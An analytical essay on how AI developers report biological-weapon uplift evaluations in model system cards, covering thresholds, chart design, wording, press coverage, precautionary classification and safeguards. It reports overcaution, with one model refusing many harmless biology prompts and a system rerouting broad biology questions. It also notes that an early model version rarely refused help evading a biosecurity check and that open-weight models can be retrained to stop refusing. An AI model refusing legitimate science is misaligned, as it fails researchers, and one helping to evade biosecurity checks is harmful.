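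Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports a trial in which people wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon with Claude than with the internet alone. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, reports that the groups had eight to ten people each and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it compared.

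Anthropic's threshold was a score five times that of the internet-only group, which averaged 25%, so reaching it would have required a score of 125%. A perfect plan would have scored 100%, so even a model that gave flawless advice would have stayed below the threshold. If the threshold applied directly to these scores, Stein-Perlman was right to call it absurd.

A five-fold threshold would make more sense if it applied to the chance that a plan works. A plan that earns twice as many marks could be far more than twice as likely to succeed, because a single missing step can make a plan fail. But Anthropic would then need a way to convert marks into chances of success, and a trial in which people only write plans can't provide one.

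The small groups also make the 25% baseline uncertain. If the true average without Claude were 15%, the threshold would be 75%, which a good plan could reach, but if it were 35%, the threshold would be 175%. A multiple of such an uncertain baseline is a poor way to define danger, even when the result is below 100%.

Anthropic did not treat Opus 4's result as proof that the model was safe. It applied the stronger protections and said, in a passage Ho and Berg quote, that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

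Altman and Bland suggested a different burden of proof for public health than for new medicines. Doctors can reasonably reject a treatment until someone shows that it works, but a lack of evidence that something is harmful may not justify doing nothing about it. By that reasoning, a developer that wants to call its model safe should have to show that any uplift is small. The developer also benefits from a high margin for what counts as small, since more models will pass. Walsh warned that companies that fund their own studies will appear to have a conflict of interest. Funding outside researchers doesn't fully solve this, because they may lack access to unreleased models or versions without safeguards.

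## How do wording and layout change what readers take from a report?

A developer can report every score correctly and still leave readers with a mistaken idea of how dangerous a model is. Their impression may depend on which other scores appear in the chart, which words describe the result and which sentence comes first. Experiments in medicine and climate science have found that wording affects readers, though not always by much. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment with the system cards of leading AI models.

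### Two redrawn charts

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti showed how much a chart's contents can matter by redrawing one chart from Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and one from OpenAI's o3 card.

Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, on six sets of multiple-choice questions: a virology test, three parts of LAB-Bench, and the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP. Readers could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of these models, but not whether it performed more like a student or a specialist. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

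The redrawn chart has its own flaw, as Reed and colleagues pointed out. It makes Gemini's lead on the virology test look bigger than it is, because the experts had to select every true statement while Gemini only had to pick one answer. Gemini would probably still lead in a fair comparison. In the o3 card, OpenAI gave a human average of 40% for the easier format, and even the older GPT-4o scored higher.

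Google had good reason to plot its own models together, since a developer needs to know how fast its models are improving. But a score can help rule out danger only if it falls below a meaningful threshold, and an earlier Gemini model's score doesn't provide one. Google based its conclusion mainly on experts' assessment of longer written answers, so the six tests may have played little part in it, but readers could not tell how much weight to give the tests.

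The o3 chart had a different problem. OpenAI used the easier virology format, and o3 scored no higher than its predecessor o1. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format and found a clear difference:

| Format | o1 | o3 | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one answer | 59% | 59% | 40% |
| Select every true statement | 35% | 44% | 22% |

The two rows use slightly different sets of questions. Even so, the first row alone would lead a reader to conclude that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology, and the second alone that they were improving quickly.

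Reed and colleagues suggested that the easier format may have been saturated and no longer able to separate the two models. But the harder format's strict marking magnifies small differences. On six-statement questions, a gap like the one between o1 and o3 could come from a difference of only about three points in accuracy on single statements. Readers would be best served by seeing results from both formats, since the easier one may have hidden an improvement that the harder one exaggerates.

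SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder format after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI could hardly have known about it. OpenAI told readers which format it had used but did not warn them that the choice might affect the comparison with o1, although it clearly explained a similar change to ProtocolQA in the same card.

The position of a caveat can matter as well. OpenAI warned that its margins of error can be too narrow on small tests, because its method accounts for variation between a model's attempts but not fully for variation between questions. This warning appears in the introduction to the dangerous capabilities section, before the biology results. It is most relevant to the ProtocolQA chart, where one version of o3 beat the median expert by about one point. With only 108 questions, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so that version could easily be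 better or worse than the median expert.

### Wording that makes results look more reassuring

Some ways of wording and ordering results recur in these reports. None of them requires a developer to write anything false.

| Device | Example | What a reader could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Leading with the highest baseline | OpenAI wrote that no version of o3 beat the experts' consensus score on laboratory know-how | The next sentence, which reports that o3 beat the 80th-percentile expert |
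| Comparing a model only with an earlier one | Google noted that Gemini 2.0 could already give many of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | How much either model helps compared with having no model |
| Using undefined adjectives | OpenAI called the risk from helping experts "limited" | How large the risk would have to be before it stopped being limited |
| Answering about novices when experts gain | OpenAI's headline was that o3 did not reach High, a level defined by help to novices | That o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat |
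| Putting the conclusion before the data | OpenAI wrote twice that o3 was below High before giving any biology results | That nothing after the results explains how they led to the conclusion |

OpenAI printed both baselines for laboratory know-how, so a careful reader will see both. Their order matters more to someone who skims the card or quotes one sentence from it. The experts' consensus is also an odd standard to lead with when the threshold concerns novices. A beginner who could consult one good expert at any time would have a large advantage, even if a group of experts would give better answers.

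Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large change over time. Suppose each of five successive models raises a novice's chance of success by 20% compared with its predecessor. A developer could truthfully describe every release as a small step, but the fifth model would make success about two and a half times as likely as it was before the first. OpenAI avoids this problem in its framework by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2021.

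Undefined adjectives are hard to avoid, because nobody has agreed on how much uplift would be dangerous. In its safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it worries about scenarios in which the model could give attackers "meaningful uplift". It used the same adjective to promote Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", according to Fortune. Readers can look up the benchmark scores and decide whether the margins are meaningful, but they have nothing to look up for the claim about uplift.

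Even the word "uplift" can be unclear. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported a "7% uplift from browsing" on the know-how test, meaning that o3 scored higher when it could search the web. That figure doesn't measure how much o3 helps a person, but someone searching the card for "uplift" could easily think it did.

Scientific papers normally put the conclusion first, which helps readers who have little time. They usually return to the conclusion after the results and discuss how well the evidence supports it. The biology section of OpenAI's o3 card ends with the know-how scores, without such a discussion, and the card then moves on to cybersecurity.

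A summary can also leave out an important part of a finding. Google wrote in its full explanation that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave people with few resources some help beyond what they would get from searching public sources, and could lower barriers at several stages. Its summary table left out both points, so people who read only the table would not learn that the model provides some uplift.

None of this shows that the developers meant to mislead anyone. OpenAI put its "on the cusp" warning in the summary at the top of the biology section, where a company trying to hide the danger would not have put it.

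### Experiments on spin in medicine

Medical researchers use "spin" to mean reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, whether or not anyone intended it. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, a study of acupuncture trials, lists several kinds, including taking a non-significant difference as proof that two treatments are equally effective. A developer can make the same mistake with an inconclusive uplift trial.

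Spin is common even in peer-reviewed journals. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 reports of trials whose main result was not statistically significant and found spin in the conclusions of 45 of the abstracts.

Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested whether spin affects readers. They took abstracts from cancer trials whose main result was not significant but whose conclusions contained spin, and wrote a second version of each without it. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract with or without spin, and asked them how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

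The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports that clinicians who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment 3.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, while those who read one without spin rated it 2.9. The difference was 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), so the true effect could be very small or about twice this estimate.

A difference of 0.71 is modest relative to how much the clinicians' ratings varied. By a rough calculation, if one clinician were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the spin would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if spin had no effect.

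The result is still notable because the clinicians should have been hard to mislead. They wrote trial reports, conducted trials and reviewed research grants. Those who read spin also rated the trials slightly less rigorous, at 4.5 compared with 5.1. Some of them may have noticed a problem and been swayed anyway, although group averages can't show whether the same people did both.

The clinicians saw only an abstract, much as a busy official might read only the summary of a system card. But spin in medicine makes a benefit look larger rather than making a danger look smaller, as reassuring wording in a system card does. Readers may also be more suspicious of a company describing its own product. The trial is therefore good evidence that wording can sway trained readers, but it doesn't show how much a system card's wording sways its readers.

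### Experiments on probability words in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a fixed list of phrases for probabilities. For example, "very likely" means more than 90% and "very unlikely" means less than 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand these phrases as the IPCC intends.

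In one study, 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimated the probability that the IPCC had in mind. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Some participants saw only the words, and others could also open the IPCC's table of definitions. Across these two groups, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the IPCC's upper limit.

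The table of definitions helped only a little. When participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities that each phrase could mean, about 14% of the ranges from people with the table fell within the IPCC's definitions, compared with 6% from people without it. Printing the numbers next to the words worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41% and lowering the median estimate for "very unlikely" to 17%.

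*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger survey, of almost 11,000 people in 17 languages, that gave similar results. In all 25 samples, people read the IPCC's probability phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their estimates were closer to the IPCC's definitions when numbers appeared beside the words. Budescu recommended giving a range of numbers with every phrase.

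One IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no reason to change the existing wording, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. He said that policymakers from 195 countries had understood it and that none had seriously objected to it. But people rarely object to a word they think they understand, and Budescu and colleagues describe an "illusion of communication" in which everyone assumes that others read a phrase the same way they do.

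Institutions also define probability terms differently. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) used guidelines for US intelligence agencies, which define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%. An official who has learned the definitions used in intelligence reports could therefore still misread a climate report.

These experiments suggest two problems for system cards. First, OpenAI defines High in a separate document, its *Preparedness Framework*. Few participants made full use of a table that was one click away, so few readers are likely to look up a definition in another document. Second, the IPCC assigns numbers to its phrases, but "meaningful" and "limited" have none. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define an event precisely before saying how likely it is, because readers may otherwise disagree about both the event and its likelihood. If a developer writes that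 a model is "unlikely to provide meaningful uplift", one reader may think there is a 5% chance that the model doubles a novice's success rate, and another may think there is a 30% chance that it helps at all.

The experiments also show that vague wording doesn't always make readers less worried. Many participants took "very unlikely" to mean something much more likely than the IPCC intended. A developer with strong evidence that a danger is small would therefore reassure readers more by stating the probability as a number.

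Researchers could test how the wording and layout of system cards affect readers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions about AI, read texts that described an AI system in either human-like or neutral terms, and then answered again. A similar study could show officials the o3 results with or without the human scores, or with the conclusion before or after the data, and ask how much they think the model would help a novice.

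### What did news coverage repeat?

Most people who hear about a system card never read it, so what they believe about it depends partly on which details other writers repeat. Two articles from 2025 show how different the resulting impressions can be.

In June 2025, two months after the o3 card came out, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (Nolan, 2025) reported in Fortune that OpenAI expected some of o3's successors to reach High, which matched the card's warning. But the article gave no test scores, so readers could not see that o3 had already beaten most of the experts on some tests.

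OpenAI's threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, but the article's summary referred to "individuals with no scientific background". Helping such people is much harder, so the article made the expected models sound more capable than OpenAI had claimed. The article also described models under Anthropic's ASL-3 protections as "powerful enough to pose significant risks", although Anthropic had applied those protections to Claude Opus 4 only as a precaution.

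*AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers from the week after o3's release, reported that o3 had scored at the 95th percentile of experts on VCT but did not mention that OpenAI had rated o3 below High. It also gave o3's score on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, which was 78% compared with the experts' 79%. OpenAI's card had reported only the written version, on which o3 fell well short of the experts' consensus. Although both versions drew on the same questions, readers of the commentary and readers of the card would have formed different ideas of how well o3 could correct laboratory protocols.

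The commentary then argued that publicly available models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because only a few hundred people have trained at the top virology programmes while hundreds of millions use AI models. This equates using a model with knowledge of virology with being a virologist. The laboratory trial at Active Site later found that most novices with such models still could not complete the work.

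AI Frontiers also objected that developers set their thresholds so high that a real virologist, who could do serious harm, would count as "not concerning enough". This is a good argument against any threshold that most experts would fail to reach, but a virologist also has practical skills that the tests don't measure.

Readers of the Fortune article learned OpenAI's conclusion and readers of the commentary learned the model's scores, so neither group could see that the two were hard to reconcile, which was the critics' main complaint. Two articles are too few to show how the press usually covers system cards, but both writers had to choose a few details from a long document. They might have reported both the scores and the conclusion if OpenAI had put them together in its summary.

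### The case for short, calm summaries

A longer report helps only the people who read it, though critics of reassuring summaries sometimes seem to want developers to print everything. According to *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, clinicians, policymakers and patients often rely heavily on the abstracts and conclusions of medical trials because reading the full text takes time. Officials who have to follow several AI companies probably rely on summaries too.

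The closest experiment to a test of system cards supports using short documents. In *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public wrote an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. Some used a full report on the system's risks and benefits, and others used a short card with plain language and a clear layout. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

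Bogucka and colleagues designed the card themselves, and a good email doesn't prove that its writer judged the risk correctly. They also cite an experiment by Bracamonte and others, in which non-experts found short descriptions of AI models easier to understand than long ones but trusted the AI slightly less. A shorter card therefore may not make a developer's model look safer.

Bogucka and colleagues note that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%", and actual rates better than relative ones. In a summary of the Active Site trial, "4 of 77 novices" should therefore be clearer to these readers than "5.2%". Bogucka and colleagues also report that red makes people think a risk is greater, so a developer could make a chart look more or less alarming without changing the data.

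There are also reasonable arguments for calm wording. A chart that shows a model beating virologists may lead readers to assume the model can do what virologists do, as the AI Frontiers commentary largely did. Repeated warnings about dangers that don't materialise could make people less willing to listen to later warnings. Emphatic claims that a model is useful for making weapons might even attract the people developers most want to keep away.

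These reasons justify explaining a high score but don't justify leaving it out. Google could have added the expert scores to its chart with a note that answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work. Readers would then have known how capable the model was and why Google did not consider that decisive.

For o3, OpenAI could have written a calm summary: "o3 beat the average person tested on virology questions and most PhD experts on laboratory know-how. It roughly matched a typical PhD scientist at correcting protocols, but scored below the experts' consensus. We have not measured how much it helps novices. We judge that it falls short of High because …" The card contains all of this information except the reason for the final judgment.

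## Is "we cannot rule it out" a more accurate conclusion?

"We cannot rule it out" is a more accurate conclusion than "the model is below the threshold" when the evidence is inconclusive, but readers learn very little from it about the size of the danger. In 2025, Anthropic and then OpenAI began using precautionary classification, treating their strongest models as past a threshold because they could not show that the models were below it. By late 2026, both companies were stating outright that new models met their thresholds for known weapons. They still offered reassurance, but now about novel weapons and the strength of their safeguards.

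### The change in 2025

Anthropic went first, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Stafforini's summary of the *System card* lists ten kinds of evaluation, from virology questions to the trial in which people planned an attack. After running them all, Anthropic still could not rule out that Opus 4 would help people who have basic scientific training, so it applied its ASL-3 protections. A few months later, Anthropic added in a footnote that the size of the risk, and even whether anyone could estimate it, was "a source of healthy debate" inside the company.

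In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it would treat the system as High anyway.

The test results had barely changed since April, when OpenAI rated o3 below High. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. Like o3, it beat the 80th-percentile expert on laboratory know-how but not the experts' consensus. Its score on open-ended ProtocolQA was the highest yet but still below the median expert's. OpenAI had also found more contamination in o3's ProtocolQA result. After the correction, the one version of o3 that had beaten the median expert no longer did.

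SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent performed at about o3's level, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. On ten questions about rare knowledge, ChatGPT agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI justified the new rating by arguing that each recent improvement might look minor by itself, but several together could push a model over the threshold. This is a good argument against judging each model only against the one before. But most of those improvements came before OpenAI released o3, so the same argument would have justified treating o3 as High. OpenAI seems to have changed its standard of proof more than its estimate of what the models could do.

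In August OpenAI repeated the "definitive evidence" sentence almost word for word in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It applied the precaution to gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that handles harder questions.

### Who has to prove what

Before the change, the companies treated a model as below the threshold unless the evidence showed otherwise. Under a precautionary rule, they treat it as above the threshold unless the evidence shows that it is below. The two rules lead to opposite conclusions only when the evidence is unclear.

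The laboratory trial at Active Site produced unclear evidence, because its results fit both no effect and a doubling of novices' success rate. If a doubling is the smallest effect that matters, a developer could truthfully summarize these results as either "We have no definitive evidence of meaningful uplift", which makes the model sound safe, or "We cannot rule out meaningful uplift", which makes it sound dangerous.

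The precautionary rule is usually better for deciding on safeguards. People could die if a developer wrongly assumes that a model is safe, whereas a developer that wrongly assumes it is dangerous spends money on filters and obstructs some legitimate research.

"We cannot rule it out" is an incomplete description of the evidence. Suppose one developer thinks there is a 3% chance that its model at least doubles a novice's success rate, and another thinks there is a 60% chance. Both could use the same sentence, and a government reading the two cards would have no reason to worry more about the second model.

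The classification is also not very informative once one model has received it, because later, stronger models get the same one. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not been capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. It had since tightened its rules because newer models could handle far more complex scientific work. Yet Anthropic had given Opus 4 and those newer models the same classification for known weapons.

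When a developer says it cannot rule out a capability, the uncertainty may last for weeks or for more than a year. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model, and by early September it had concluded that the model, GPT-6 Astra, did reach Critical. For biology, more than a year passed between OpenAI's first precautionary rating and November 2026, when it said plainly that new models met High. Readers of the original announcements could not have known which question would soon be settled.

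### The cards of 2026

During 2026 the wording about known weapons became firmer, while the wording about novel weapons became less certain.

| Release | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" either way | Below CB-2 |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Anthropic treated it as CB-1 | Below CB-2, but "a much less clear judgment" |
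| GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI treated all three versions as High | Below Critical |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Anthropic treated it as CB-1 | Below CB-2 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic judged that it has CB-1 capabilities | Below CB-2, "with some uncertainty" |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November | OpenAI determined that both meet High | Below Critical |

Anthropic explained its reasoning most fully for Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public. For each test, Anthropic gave a benchmark, a result that it would consider notable. The model passed some of these benchmarks and missed others:

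| Test | Benchmark | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | 57.4% | Yes |
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 | Yes |
| Experts' ratings of the model's help, for CB-1 | Median of at least 2 out of 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Experts' ratings of the model's help, for CB-2 | At least a third give it 4 | None did | No |
| Protocol-writing trial | Fewer than 1.8 critical errors out of 18 | 4.3 | No |
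| Scenario-planning trial | One plan that owes much to the model and could credibly work | None | No |

More than a dozen experts tried to use the model to plan an attack and then rated how helpful it was. A rating of 2 means the model gives specific, usable information that saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it offers insights few people in the world could provide. Two biology experts gave it a 3. The experts often found that the model helped most where the user knew least, although one warned that people may just not notice errors outside their own field.

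In the protocol trial, biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write full instructions for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet.

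Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical errors. The groups are too small to rank models reliably. People who used the even older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those who used Opus 4.6, but they were in an earlier trial and could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

In the scenario trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophe, and the graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. A trial this small offers only limited reassurance. If one in five such biologists could write a workable plan with the model's help, about one in ten trials of this size would still produce no workable plan.

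Neither trial included people with only basic technical training, the group CB-1 is about. If biologists with PhDs can't write a complete protocol with the model's help, beginners probably can't either, at least in 16 hours. The trials are therefore some evidence against CB-1, but the experts' ratings and the automated tests are evidence for it, so "hard to be confident" was a fair summary.

In June Anthropic was much more direct, writing that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This describes what people could do with the model, so it is more informative than "we cannot rule it out". But "significantly" still has no number attached, and neither does "limited", the word Anthropic had used in April for Mythos Preview's uplift on novel weapons. Anthropic later used "limited" for Claude Sonnet 5 too, although it is a less capable model.

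Anthropic and OpenAI then stopped wording their conclusions as precautions. In July, Anthropic was still "treating" Claude Opus 5 as a CB-1 model, but in September it judged that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities and could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. OpenAI had been "treating" GPT-5.6 as High, then determined in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that the models "meet" the High threshold.

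Better scores don't explain OpenAI's change. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that results on the tests for High had fallen slightly. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio found mixed changes in biology and no distinct jump. OpenAI may have had other evidence, or it may no longer have seen a practical difference between treating a model as High and finding that it is High, since the safeguards are the same either way.

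Anthropic has adopted a version of the second view. It explained in the Mythos Preview card that it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold if the protections are already in place, because the question is then "less load-bearing". That makes sense for a company deciding what to do, but the missing detail is a loss for readers, who want to know how dangerous the model would be if the protections failed.

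### Does the wording overstate weak evidence?

Sceptics think precautionary classifications make a speculative danger look established. They draw on the argument, made in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and by Olvera, that an attacker needs more than information. On this view, a company that labels a model "High" without evidence of uplift is giving its own guess official status.

Some of the companies' evidence supports the sceptics. OpenAI asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. The experts thought inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills and critical judgement. They also found that the system gave wrong details that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars.

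The same experts saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers moving between fields. They thought the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice. OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify how persistent a novice has to be, so both sides can find support in this exercise.

Anthropic's later statement about Opus 4 concerned skilled users and dangerous research, while its precaution was about beginners and known weapons. The statement might also seem to prove the sceptics right, since it suggests that the company had protected a model that could not do much, but a model that is little help to an expert may still be useful to a beginner.

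The overstatement often comes from readers rather than developers. OpenAI said plainly what evidence it lacked, and Anthropic called its decision precautionary. When Fortune described models under ASL-3 as powerful enough to pose significant risks, it presented uncertainty as a finding. Developers could make this mistake less likely by using a clearer label. "High" is misleading when it means "we don't know", because anyone who sees it in a table will miss the caveat.

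Overstating the danger also does harm. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions made Anthropic's system switch users to a weaker model. SecureBio regularly tests whether models will answer a set of prompts that includes harmless ones. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts until early November 2026, and about 57% after that. These restrictions hinder scientists with legitimate questions whether or not the danger is real.

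Evidence of misuse is starting to appear, but it is inconclusive. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had stopped several attempts in 2026 by scientists whose research could have helped develop biological weapons. Anthropic could not always tell whether they were working on weapons or on medicine. These users were scientists, while CB-1 and High are about people with basic training. The cases suggest that someone may want this kind of help, but they don't show how much the models helped or how many similar users Anthropic missed.

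The sceptics are right that a precautionary classification is not evidence of danger, but to show that the classification is inaccurate, they would need evidence that the uplift is small. The trials so far have been too small or too old to provide that evidence for current models. The sceptics' criticism is stronger against the firmer statements of late 2026, because a company that says a model *has* a dangerous capability should be able to say what persuaded it.

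### Has the reassurance moved up a level?

Stein-Perlman and other critics have the opposite worry, that a developer can concede one threshold while reassuring readers about the next, and can also replace the claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous with the claim that its safeguards will work.

Anthropic's treatment of novel weapons is the clearest example of the first move. In April 2026, CB-2 still covered significant help with these weapons for threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic admitted in the Mythos Preview card that on "a very literal reading" many models already gave this help, simply by making those actors more productive. It said it would probably revise the wording.

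Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May, so that it now depends on whether a model could substitute for a world-leading specialist. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced actors but was below CB-2. If that uplift extends to novel weapons, placing the model below CB-2 would have been very hard to defend under the wording used two months earlier.

Anthropic gave notice of the change in April and listed the new threshold among the policy changes in its August *Risk Report* (2026). It had a good reason for the change, because a threshold that every useful model crosses can't help anyone decide what to do. But it changed the threshold just as its models were getting close to it. Readers who saw "below CB-2" in both April and June could easily have thought that Anthropic was applying the same test.

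Outsiders who examined the conclusions about novel weapons have mostly agreed with them. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post, the reviewers thought Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2. Mowshowitz doubted that GPT-6.2 deserved a Critical rating in biology, though he was not confident. OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, would come up with dangerous new ideas. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the experts found it struggled to combine known concepts creatively.

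These conclusions depend on the opinions of very few people. The LessWrong reviewers estimated that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations, and only three assessed its help with chemical weapons. They also suspected that Anthropic had not drawn out the model's full abilities. On a biological sequence design task, people could spend two to three hours, while the model got about $50 worth of tokens, less than anyone with serious intentions could afford.

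OpenAI had an outside company test how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out without help. According to the passage Turner quotes, OpenAI has no threshold yet for "concerning uplift" on this test. Stein-Perlman had made a similar complaint about o3.

Anthropic did better on this point because it said in advance that it would treat a rating of 4 from a third of the experts as a sign of CB-2. But it acknowledged that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of its most objective tests across all types of risk. It therefore had to rely on trends, which are noisy, and personal judgements, which may be unreliable. The companies' tests for known weapons had similarly stopped providing reassurance by mid-2025.

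### From what a model can do to what the safeguards stop

Once a developer accepts that a model is dangerous without safeguards, its case for releasing the model depends on those safeguards. Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, are an unusually clear example because they are the same underlying model, as Anthropic explains on its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic gives Mythos only to organisations it has vetted, and offers Fable more widely with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. If those safeguards failed, a Fable user could do anything in biology that Mythos can do. OpenAI likewise lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards in the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers its model for the life sciences.

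The companies describe their safeguards as vaguely as they describe uplift. OpenAI said its protections for GPT-5.6 "sufficiently minimize" the risks, which is the standard in its own framework. Anthropic said its protections made the risk of catastrophe from Mythos Preview in the CB-1 category "very low but not negligible". A reader can't tell from either phrase how often a determined person would get past the safeguards.

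A summary can also leave out biology. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists the seven most important things to know about the model's safety, and none of them mentions biology. The first is the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity, and most of the others are about how the model behaves and how well it resists misuse.

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show that a true statement about safeguards can leave out something important. OpenAI protects the model by training it to refuse and by running separate filters on users' conversations. When SecureBio tested an early version with the filters off, the model rarely refused requests for help getting around a biosecurity check. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every such request.

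The versions with all their protections refused every request on the test, so OpenAI could have truthfully reported this about its product from the start. Readers would not have known that one of the two protections was barely working and that the refusals depended on the other.

A statement about safeguards can also go out of date. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio points out that system cards show how safeguards performed at launch but not afterwards. It now regularly gives the same 542 biology prompts to models from ten developers. Most results were steady between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model's answers to harmless questions changed suddenly, which shows that behaviour can shift after release. A conclusion about what a model knows doesn't usually have this problem, because adjusting a filter doesn't reduce the model's knowledge.

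Developers can shift their focus from capability to safeguards without avoiding the question, because if a model can help people make weapons, the reader most needs to know whether the protections work. But developers then have to show both how much harm the model could do without protections and how likely the protections are to fail. Under the precautionary approach, companies have said less about the potential harm, and they have not yet said enough about how likely the protections are to fail.

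### Developers that make neither claim

Other companies have published much less. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no trial with human participants for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI as of July 2025.

In 2025, DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI all released their leading models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Users can retrain such a model so that it no longer refuses, and they can run it without the developer's filters. When developers of open-weight models write that they cannot rule out a danger, they therefore can't honestly add that their safeguards reduce it, as developers of closed models can.

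Developers of open-weight models need better evidence about what their models can do than developers of closed models do. But Meta published no biological results for Llama 4. SecureBio and others can test open-weight models after release, but by then people have already downloaded them, and the developer can't take them back.

Precautionary classification may even discourage developers from running tests or publishing the results, because a developer that reports an uncertain result after careful testing has to add safeguards, restrict access and explain itself to critics.

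## What would a report need to contain for outsiders to check its conclusion?

Outsiders can check a conclusion if the developer explains how it tested the model, what it compared the results with, why those results support the conclusion and which results would have changed it. Developers can publish most of this without helping an attacker. But researchers who audited three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025 found that none set out specific results that would have changed its conclusion. California has since made some reporting compulsory, but its law doesn't explicitly require developers to set out such results.

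### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM in August 2025 as a checklist for developers and a marking scheme for readers. They started from a checklist that Luca Righetti, a co-author, had made for analysing earlier reports, and revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

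| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a developer should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the model, and which scores would rule a danger in or out |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the test has, and how often graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version took the test, and with which safeguards and tools |
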